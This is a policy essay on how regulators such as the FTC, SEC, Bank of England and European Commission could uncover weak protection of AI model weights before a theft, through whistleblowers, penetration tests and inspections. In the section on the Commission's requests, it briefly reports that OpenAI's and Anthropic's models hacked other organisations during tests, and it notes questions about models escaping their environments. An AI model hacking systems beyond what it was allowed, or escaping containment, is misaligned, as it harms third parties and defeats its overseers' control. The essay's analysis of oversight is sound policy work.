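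Sayidali and colleagues prefer the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect employees nationwide who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Theft by a hostile state easily qualifies as a danger to national security. The bill also expressly covers security lapses that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal advanced AI technology, which was the subject of Aschenbrenner's memo.

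In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections that also covered contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The protections had not become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote that August. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that whistleblower protections still deserved Congress's attention, but did not include them in their minimum demands.

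### Paying for tips

Protection from retaliation at best leaves whistleblowers where they started, so some agencies also pay them. The SEC gives a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects when the whistleblower's original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Its largest award, in 2023, was about $279 million. If an insider's tip had led to Yahoo's $35 million penalty, the award would have been $3.5 million to $10.5 million.

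Anthropic's employees have a stronger reason to consider going to the SEC now that the company is listed. They would need evidence that it had misled investors, for example by claiming in its filings to have controls that engineers knew it lacked. Weak security that the company had honestly disclosed would not be enough.

The FTC has no reward program for whistleblowers, and the FTC Act does not itself protect private employees who report their employers. Some go to the agency anyway. In 2022, Twitter's former security chief, Peiter Zatko, alleged to the FTC that the company had misled the agency about its security. A bill introduced in 2021 would have created rewards and protections for FTC whistleblowers, but it did not pass.

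Copying the SEC's scheme, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected, would do little for weight security, because a first violation of Section 5 normally brings no civil penalty from which to pay them. Schein did pay $250,000, but a whistleblower's share would have been only $25,000 to $75,000. A senior engineer at an AI developer might give up far more than that by leaving. To attract such people, Congress would have to pay them a fixed amount or let the FTC seek penalties for first offences.

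### Suing over false claims to the government

The False Claims Act has a better record of recovering money without a breach. It applies to anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money. A private person can sue on the government's behalf, and the suit stays secret while the Justice Department decides whether to take it over. The defendant can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. The whistleblower normally receives 15% to 25% of the proceeds if the department takes over the case, and 25% to 30% if it doesn't.

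The Justice Department has used the law against contractors that exaggerated their cybersecurity. In 2025 it announced three settlements that began with insiders:

| Organisation | Main allegation | Settlement | Whistleblower's share | Was there a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raytheon, its parent RTX and Nightwing, which bought the business | Required controls missing from a system used for 29 defence contracts and subcontracts | $8.4 million | About $1.5 million | None alleged |
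| Illumina | Gene-sequencing machines sold to agencies with security flaws and false claims to meet standards | $9.8 million | $1.9 million | None alleged |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | A lab without antivirus software, and a false security score | $875,000 | About $201,000, for two people | None alleged |

The government maintained that Illumina's claims were false whether or not anyone had breached the machines. Georgia Tech had protested publicly that there had been no breach or leak, but its research corporation still paid to settle. In these False Claims Act cases, the government alleges that it paid for security it didn't get. This is close to the argument Judge Donato suggested in D-Link, except that the injured customer is the government. None of the three defendants admitted liability, so the settlements don't prove the allegations.

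The whistleblowers were a former engineering director at Raytheon, a former manager at Illumina and two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team. Each had seen inside a system that no customer could inspect. The False Claims Act protects contractors as well as employees, and someone who loses a job for trying to stop a false claim can recover double back pay.

AI developers sell to the government too. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If such a contract required a developer to protect its weights to a stated standard, and the developer falsely certified compliance, an engineer could sue without showing that anyone had stolen the weights.

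Most security clauses in government contracts, however, protect the government's information, not the supplier's. A developer that protected an agency's conversations but left its own weights exposed could still comply with the contract. The false claim must also be material to the government's decision to pay. Damages are three times the government's loss, which is small if the contract price is low. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 for a year. Each false claim would still carry a penalty of up to about $28,600, but a handful of invoices would not produce a large reward.

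### Outsiders who break in

Security researchers can supply evidence that insiders won't provide. In September 2026 CBS News reported that Hacktron, a security company, had got into OpenAI. The following month another security startup, Cathedral, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet, Cathedral said the agents had reached salary records and internal messages.

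Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or conversations. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking Anthropic's bug bounty rules. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

The intrusion provides little direct evidence about the weights. A well-designed company keeps its payroll and its models on separate systems, so that someone who reaches one can't reach the other. If Anthropic is right about what the agents reached, that separation may have worked, or the agents may have stopped before testing it. But an intruder who can read employees' messages may learn who has access to the weights and how to impersonate those people.

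For the FTC, the exposed customer details may matter more. They are ordinary consumer information, which its staff are used to investigating, and the breach has a known date, an intruder who is willing to talk and a company that has confirmed part of what happened. Staff who opened an investigation on that basis could also ask whether the same supplier's software connected to anything near the weights, though they might not, given their usual focus on consumer data.

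The FTC would need to check Cathedral's story, which it failed to do with Tiversa's in the LabMD case. Cathedral, a security startup, benefits from the publicity of breaking into a famous company, and Anthropic benefits from making the intrusion sound minor. The FTC could use logs to resolve much of the disagreement.

A researcher would have to gain access to the weights to prove that they were exposed, and few would take that risk. Unauthorised access to a computer is a federal crime. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but a company can still sue, and it sets the rules of its own bug bounty. A researcher who copied even part of a model as proof would also create another copy that someone could steal.

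Careful developers will hire testers to attack the systems that hold the weights. The developer owns the results, usually under a confidentiality agreement. The FTC can demand the results once it has opened an investigation, but they won't prompt one unless somebody leaks them. Ignoring warnings is still risky for a developer. The FTC faulted Fandango for having no proper way to receive researchers' reports, and it could make the same complaint about a developer that left a report about its weights unread.

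### Checking a developer's published promises

Anyone can read what a developer has promised and compare it with what is publicly known. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, did this with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the protections the company will apply as its models become more dangerous. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) begins with the policy's list of attackers Anthropic had promised to resist, which included corporate espionage teams.

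Anthropic runs its models in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers could use Claude in many regions, so Habryka inferred that a large number of these data centres held copies of the weights. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a team to take the weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. A computer is very hard to protect from someone who can open it up, so Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its commitment.

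Habryka did not think such a theft was likely. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He also did not think Anthropic was especially reckless to use their data centres, but he objected that it had promised more in its policy than it could deliver.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions for its partners. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. Another Anthropic employee argued that the policy did not cover Habryka's scenario, because a change in May 2025 had excluded "sophisticated insiders", who could include an executive at a cloud provider.

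Much of the remaining argument was about the word "insider". Habryka had taken it to mean Anthropic's own staff, perhaps 50 to 100 people with the right access, and thought the broader meaning would exclude 2,000 to 3,000. The employee doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that the policy excluded people with access to the *systems* that process the weights, a much larger group. He said nobody he had asked outside Anthropic shared the company's reading, though this was not a scientific survey.

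Habryka could establish what Anthropic had promised and roughly where its weights were, but not whether the machines encrypted the weights in memory, who could log in to those machines, or what the cloud companies had agreed to in their contracts. He acknowledged that publishing these details might help attackers, so Clinton had a good reason not to answer fully. The FTC could get the contracts and access records with a civil investigative demand, without making them public.

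The ambiguity would not necessarily protect a company in a deception case. Under the FTC's policy, a company is liable if reasonable customers might take a false meaning from its claim, even if they might also take a true one. The FTC also presumes that an express claim is material, but it would still have to show that the company's policy was addressed to customers. A bank choosing an AI supplier might well read that policy, but most chatbot subscribers have never heard of it. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by banning materially false statements about a developer's management of catastrophic risk, whoever reads them. It exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, and only the state attorney general can seek the penalty.

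The employee instead concluded from the exchange that the policy should probably be less specific, because it was hard to know in advance which protections would matter most. That is a reasonable view of security planning, but a less specific policy would also give outsiders fewer promises to check.

A developer can protect itself from a deception claim even better by admitting a weakness, as Anthropic has done with state attackers. Judge Donato held in D-Link that a disclaimer does not automatically excuse a deceptive statement, but the disclaimer he criticised was a sweeping one that made customers bear the risk of anything false in the company's security policy. A clear warning about a particular attacker is much more useful to customers, and the law should encourage it.

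The admission could count against the developer in an unfairness case, but the FTC would still need to show likely injury, which it failed to do against D-Link. A developer that admits its security is poor is therefore safer from the FTC than one that has somewhat better security and boasts about it.

Congress could at least make it harder for AI companies to stay silent. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that a Senate measure would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. SB 53 lets developers redact details from their published frameworks if disclosing them would endanger the developers' security, but it requires them to keep the unredacted information for five years, so an FTC investigator could ask for it.

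## Inspecting security before anything is stolen

The FTC can question a developer about its security without accusing it of anything. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to file reports or answer specific questions in writing. Banks and a few other businesses are exempt, but AI developers are not. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the US Supreme Court upheld an order that made salt producers report how they were complying with an earlier decree. The court held that an agency may investigate just to make sure nobody is breaking the law.

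The FTC mostly uses these orders to study an industry. In January 2024 it sent them to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to learn about partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. In September 2025 it asked seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. It could ask leading developers who can reach the machines that hold their weights, how long they keep the logs, and whether any tester has managed to extract a copy. A study of ten or more companies usually needs clearance from the White House budget office, but the FTC could cover the leading developers with fewer than ten orders.

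A company can petition to quash a 6(b) order, as it can a civil investigative demand. If it ignores the order, it eventually owes a penalty of roughly $700 a day. That is a trivial amount for a large developer, so a court order is the more serious threat. Lying in an answer is a federal crime.

In a 6(b) study, however, FTC staff read the developer's written answers, and nobody from the government inspects its network. Staff can learn about weaknesses the developer already knows of and compare its answers with its public promises, but they will miss any weakness the developer has missed. A developer that has never detected an intruder can truthfully answer that it knows of no intrusions.

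### Facebook's assessments

Under a consent order, the company hires an outside firm to assess it periodically. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012, after the FTC accused it of deceiving users about privacy, and the accounting firm PwC carried out the assessments.

A personality-quiz app then collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never used the app, and its developer passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper report in December 2015. PwC's assessment covering February 2015 to February 2017 nevertheless concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively enough. The full scandal became public in March 2018, again through press reports.

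Megan Gray, a lawyer who studied the FTC's assessments, argued that people mistook them for audits. An assessor could rely heavily on managers' assertions about their own controls. In PwC's defence, its job was to judge Facebook's privacy programme, not to look for apps that had misused data. But an assessment of weight security could fail in the same way. The assessor might confirm that a developer has an alert for large uploads without checking whether the alert goes off.

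The FTC has since tightened its orders. Under Facebook's 2019 settlement, the FTC must approve the assessor, who may not rely mainly on managers' assertions. The agency's data-security orders from that year, including Equifax's, require assessors to identify the evidence for their conclusions, which can include interviews and samples of records. A company can't use legal privilege to keep the assessor's supporting documents from the FTC. DFRLab found that the wording of the agency's orders had changed little for most of two decades before the LabMD ruling led the agency to make them more specific.

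These are improvements, but an assessor who samples records isn't trying to break in. The assessments also cover only companies already under an order, and usually only consumers' information. Google and Meta, for example, have outside assessors because of old privacy cases that weren't about model weights. The FTC would have to name the weights in a new order for assessors to cover them.

### How a Bank of England test works

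Financial regulators go further and have people attack a company's systems. In Britain they have done this since 2014 through CBEST, a programme of "threat-led penetration tests" in which hired testers imitate the attackers a particular bank is likely to face. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* says regulators usually choose firms for a test as part of routine supervision. They can also request one after an incident, and a firm can volunteer.

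The firm first sets up a small control group of senior staff. Nobody else at the firm, including the security team, knows about the test, because one purpose is to see whether that team notices the attack. The regulator and the control group agree which systems the testers should attack and what they should try to do there, such as copy data. The firm then hires two accredited companies, one to study its likely attackers and one to imitate their attacks. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST implementation guide*, this stage takes about six weeks.

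The intelligence company spends about ten weeks finding out what a real attacker could learn about the firm. It looks for exposed servers and leaked documents, keeping direct contact with the firm's network to a minimum to avoid alerting anyone. It also works out who might attack the firm and writes fictional scenarios modelled on real attacks. It must always consider corrupt employees and compromised suppliers as possible routes in.

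The testing stage takes about 14 weeks, including planning and review. The testers attack the firm's live systems and report their progress roughly weekly. If they get stuck, the control group can help them past an obstacle so that they have time to test the defences behind it. The control group can halt the test if it might disrupt a service.

Afterwards the testers show how far they got and say what they think they could have done with more time and money. They also interview the security team about its response. The firm draws up a repair plan, and the regulator reviews it and tracks the repairs, often for another six to twelve months.

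A firm might cheat by leaving its weakest systems out of the test, warning its security team or pressing the testers for a more favorable report. The testers are supposed to tell the regulator if they suspect any of this. Europe's equivalent framework is TIBER-EU, and EU law now requires important financial firms to undergo such tests at least every three years.

An AI developer could use much the same procedure. To avoid risking the real weights, testers could try to steal a dummy file of the same size, stored on the same machines and behind the same controls. If they got it out without anyone noticing, a spy could probably do the same with the real weights.

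### What the testers found

The latest published results, in the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), come from 13 assessments. The testers exploited unpatched machines, weak passwords, and help desks that did little to check who was calling. Some staff kept their login details in spreadsheets. The Bank of England counted 469 successful tactics, about 36 per assessment.

Some firms were slow to detect the attack, and some were poor at detecting data leaving their networks, which is what an AI developer most needs to detect. The published findings are anonymous and don't say how many firms had each weakness. But these are large financial firms in a country that has run such tests for over a decade, and a regulator that waited for thefts could have learned little of this.

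The firms also rated their own threat intelligence work, and the average scores beat the targets in every category. These scores don't contradict the test results, because threat intelligence is only one part of security. But a regulator that saw only the firms' self-assessments would have had a much more favorable view of their security.

### Passing a test

The Bank of England says that CBEST is not a pass/fail test, which is important when the attackers are states. Testers who get a dummy model out have proved that the developer's defences can fail, but even if they can't get it out, a foreign intelligence service might still succeed.

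Capable state hackers were among the attackers that testers most often imitated in 2025, but testers can't do everything a state can. A state can spend years on one target, bribe or threaten an employee, and use zero-days. CBEST testers have to obey the law, and physical attacks may be outside the scope of the test. The testing stage lasts 14 weeks, which is shorter than the median of 122 days that spies in Mandiant's investigations stayed hidden before they were discovered. At 1 megabit a second, testers would need almost the whole stage to upload a terabyte.

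Suppose that a capable state could steal the weights of 80 out of 100 developers, and that testers would break into 60% of those 80. The testers would then break into 48 developers and fail to break into 52. But 32 of those 52 would still be vulnerable to the state, so a developer that passed the test would have a 62% chance of being vulnerable. That is lower than the 80% chance before testing, but still too high to call the developer secure.

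| Share of vulnerable developers that testers break into | Chance that a developer that passed is still vulnerable |
|---|---|
| 30% | 74% |
| 60% | 62% |
| 90% | 29% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why the testers' skill matters so much. A regulator learns almost nothing when a developer passes a cheap test that rarely finds anything, and the developer may advertise the result anyway.

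A test of current defences also isn't designed to find past thefts. The intelligence stage helps a little, because the firm can give the intelligence company its secret project names to search for outside the firm, and finding one might reveal an old breach. But to find an undetected theft of weights, inspectors would have to go through the developer's old logs. If the logs are gone, inspectors can still usefully report that the developer could not have known whether anyone had taken its model, though this wouldn't show that a theft had occurred.

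### What the European Commission can inspect

The European Commission can already inspect AI developers without waiting for a breach. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. Under *Article 92* of the Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or if the information it has gathered isn't enough to judge whether the provider is complying. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

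The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may demand access to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can ask for every level of access that the developer gives its employees. An inspector with that access could see who can copy the weights and whether the limits on uploads work.

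But the power is to evaluate a model, and a thief may begin with an engineer's laptop or a supplier's software. The rules clearly cover the machines that host the model, but a developer might well argue that they don't allow a covert test attack on its whole company, of the kind British banks have to accept.

One of the new rules could make theft easier. The Commission may require a developer to switch off logging of the Commission's own access, as far as necessary to keep an evaluation sound and confidential. This is reasonable, because a developer that could watch the evaluators might work out what they were testing and prepare its model for it. But if a spy took over an evaluator's account, the developer would have no record of what the spy did. It would be safer for the Commission, or someone else the developer can't influence, to keep those logs.

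The outside experts must follow security protocols, and the Commission has to assess those protocols before it appoints the experts. The rules don't set a standard as specific as RAND's SL4 or SL5. If a developer spends years getting its own network to that level and then has to open it to a less secure expert, a state attacker will target the expert.

### The requests and the planned investigations

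The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the act since 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the office asked, among other things, what developers do to stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model. The office also asked what access developers give outside evaluators and whether they act on the evaluators' advice.

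Those are the right questions, and the Commission didn't need a known theft to ask them. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* notes that the requests came only weeks after several well-publicised security incidents at AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models hacked other organisations during tests.

The Commission has since pursued those two companies in particular, Euronews reported in October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape from.

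The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. As of 6 December, neither had opened, and the Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

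So Europe's first big AI investigations may begin as an FTC case would, with an incident that the companies made public. It's too early to conclude that the Commission will always wait for an incident, since its powers were only weeks old when it sent the first requests. But a regulator that can inspect without a breach may not do so, particularly when it's already busy with known incidents. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that only 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety.

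The companies may also dispute the Commission's authority. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, while some lawyers doubt that the act covers them. A developer could raise a similar objection if the Commission wanted to inspect an unreleased model.

In September, a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This power gives developers a strong reason to let inspectors in, but using it would not affect a stolen copy.

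### American proposals

Three proposals in the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with some of these powers. They would set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in December 2026 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None had become law as of 4 December.

The proposals differ in how closely the government would inspect security. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so an evaluator who found weak security might have no rule to enforce. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would give the regulator leverage, but a spy can steal a model months before its release, while the developer is still training it.

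The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Someone who works there every day could notice problems a visitor might miss, such as managers routinely skipping an approval or nobody reading the alerts. But evaluators whose job is to test whether a model is dangerous may not know how to test a network. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start.

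Anthropic has proposed a narrower framework that would require large developers to run regular penetration tests covering their weights, research secrets, training systems and insider threats. Developers would tell a government agency only the categories of the findings and the progress of repairs. The agency might therefore learn that a developer had two problems with access controls and had fixed one, but not whether the other exposed the weights.

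Under this arrangement the developer would choose its testers and decide how hard they tried. Anthropic separately proposes reviews of companies' risk reports, where it recognises the danger of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign them at random. The same safeguard would make sense for penetration tests. Anthropic also supports trials of tests run by or with the government. These tests could use what intelligence agencies know about foreign hackers.

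### Keeping the results safe

Developers can be reluctant to let inspectors in for self-serving reasons or for good ones. Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems, but a developer that opens those systems to every assessor creates more accounts for spies to steal. It would be safer to give access to a few well-protected inspectors than to many with weak security.

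Inspection results are also worth stealing, because a full report on a developer's defences would save an intruder months of work. In January 2024 hackers got into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything, but it warned the plants that the hackers might have seen the documents. A government office that collected similar reports on every leading AI developer would be an even better target.

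The Bank of England reduces this risk by having each firm choose a code name for its test and remove server names, internet addresses and other technical details from reports before sending them to the regulator. The regulator still learns how far the testers got in each scenario. This seems a better compromise than Anthropic's categories, because an official can tell a serious failure from a minor one without having instructions for repeating the attack. The full report can stay with the developer, where an inspector can read it on a machine with no outside connection.

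### What the FTC could do with a report

An inspection report could give the FTC most of what it normally gets from a breach. Suppose testers copied a dummy model to an outside server in March and the developer's security team never noticed. Suppose the developer then promised to fix the problem by June but hadn't done so by December. The FTC would have a date, a specific weakness and proof that managers knew about it. If the developer had meanwhile told business customers that it monitored all outgoing data, the FTC would also have the start of a deception case.

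The FTC would still have to prove likely injury to consumers in an unfairness case. A successful test shows that an attacker could take the weights, which is much better evidence than the FTC had against D-Link, but the agency would also need evidence of what a thief would probably do with them.

The report also has to reach the FTC. The Bank of England uses CBEST to supervise banks, and the EU's rules protect developers' confidential information, so neither system would routinely send the FTC a report on an AI developer. A new US inspection law could require the inspector to tell the FTC about any serious weakness that a developer has not fixed by an agreed deadline. Developers could then be frank with inspectors about weaknesses they were fixing without triggering an FTC case.

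Until Congress passes such a law, the FTC could use Section 6(b) to ask developers for the results of tests they have already paid for. Developers might respond by commissioning fewer tests, or by having lawyers commission them in the hope of keeping the results privileged. The agency could discourage this by also asking each developer when it last had outside testers try to steal its weights, and treating the absence of any such test as a reason to investigate.
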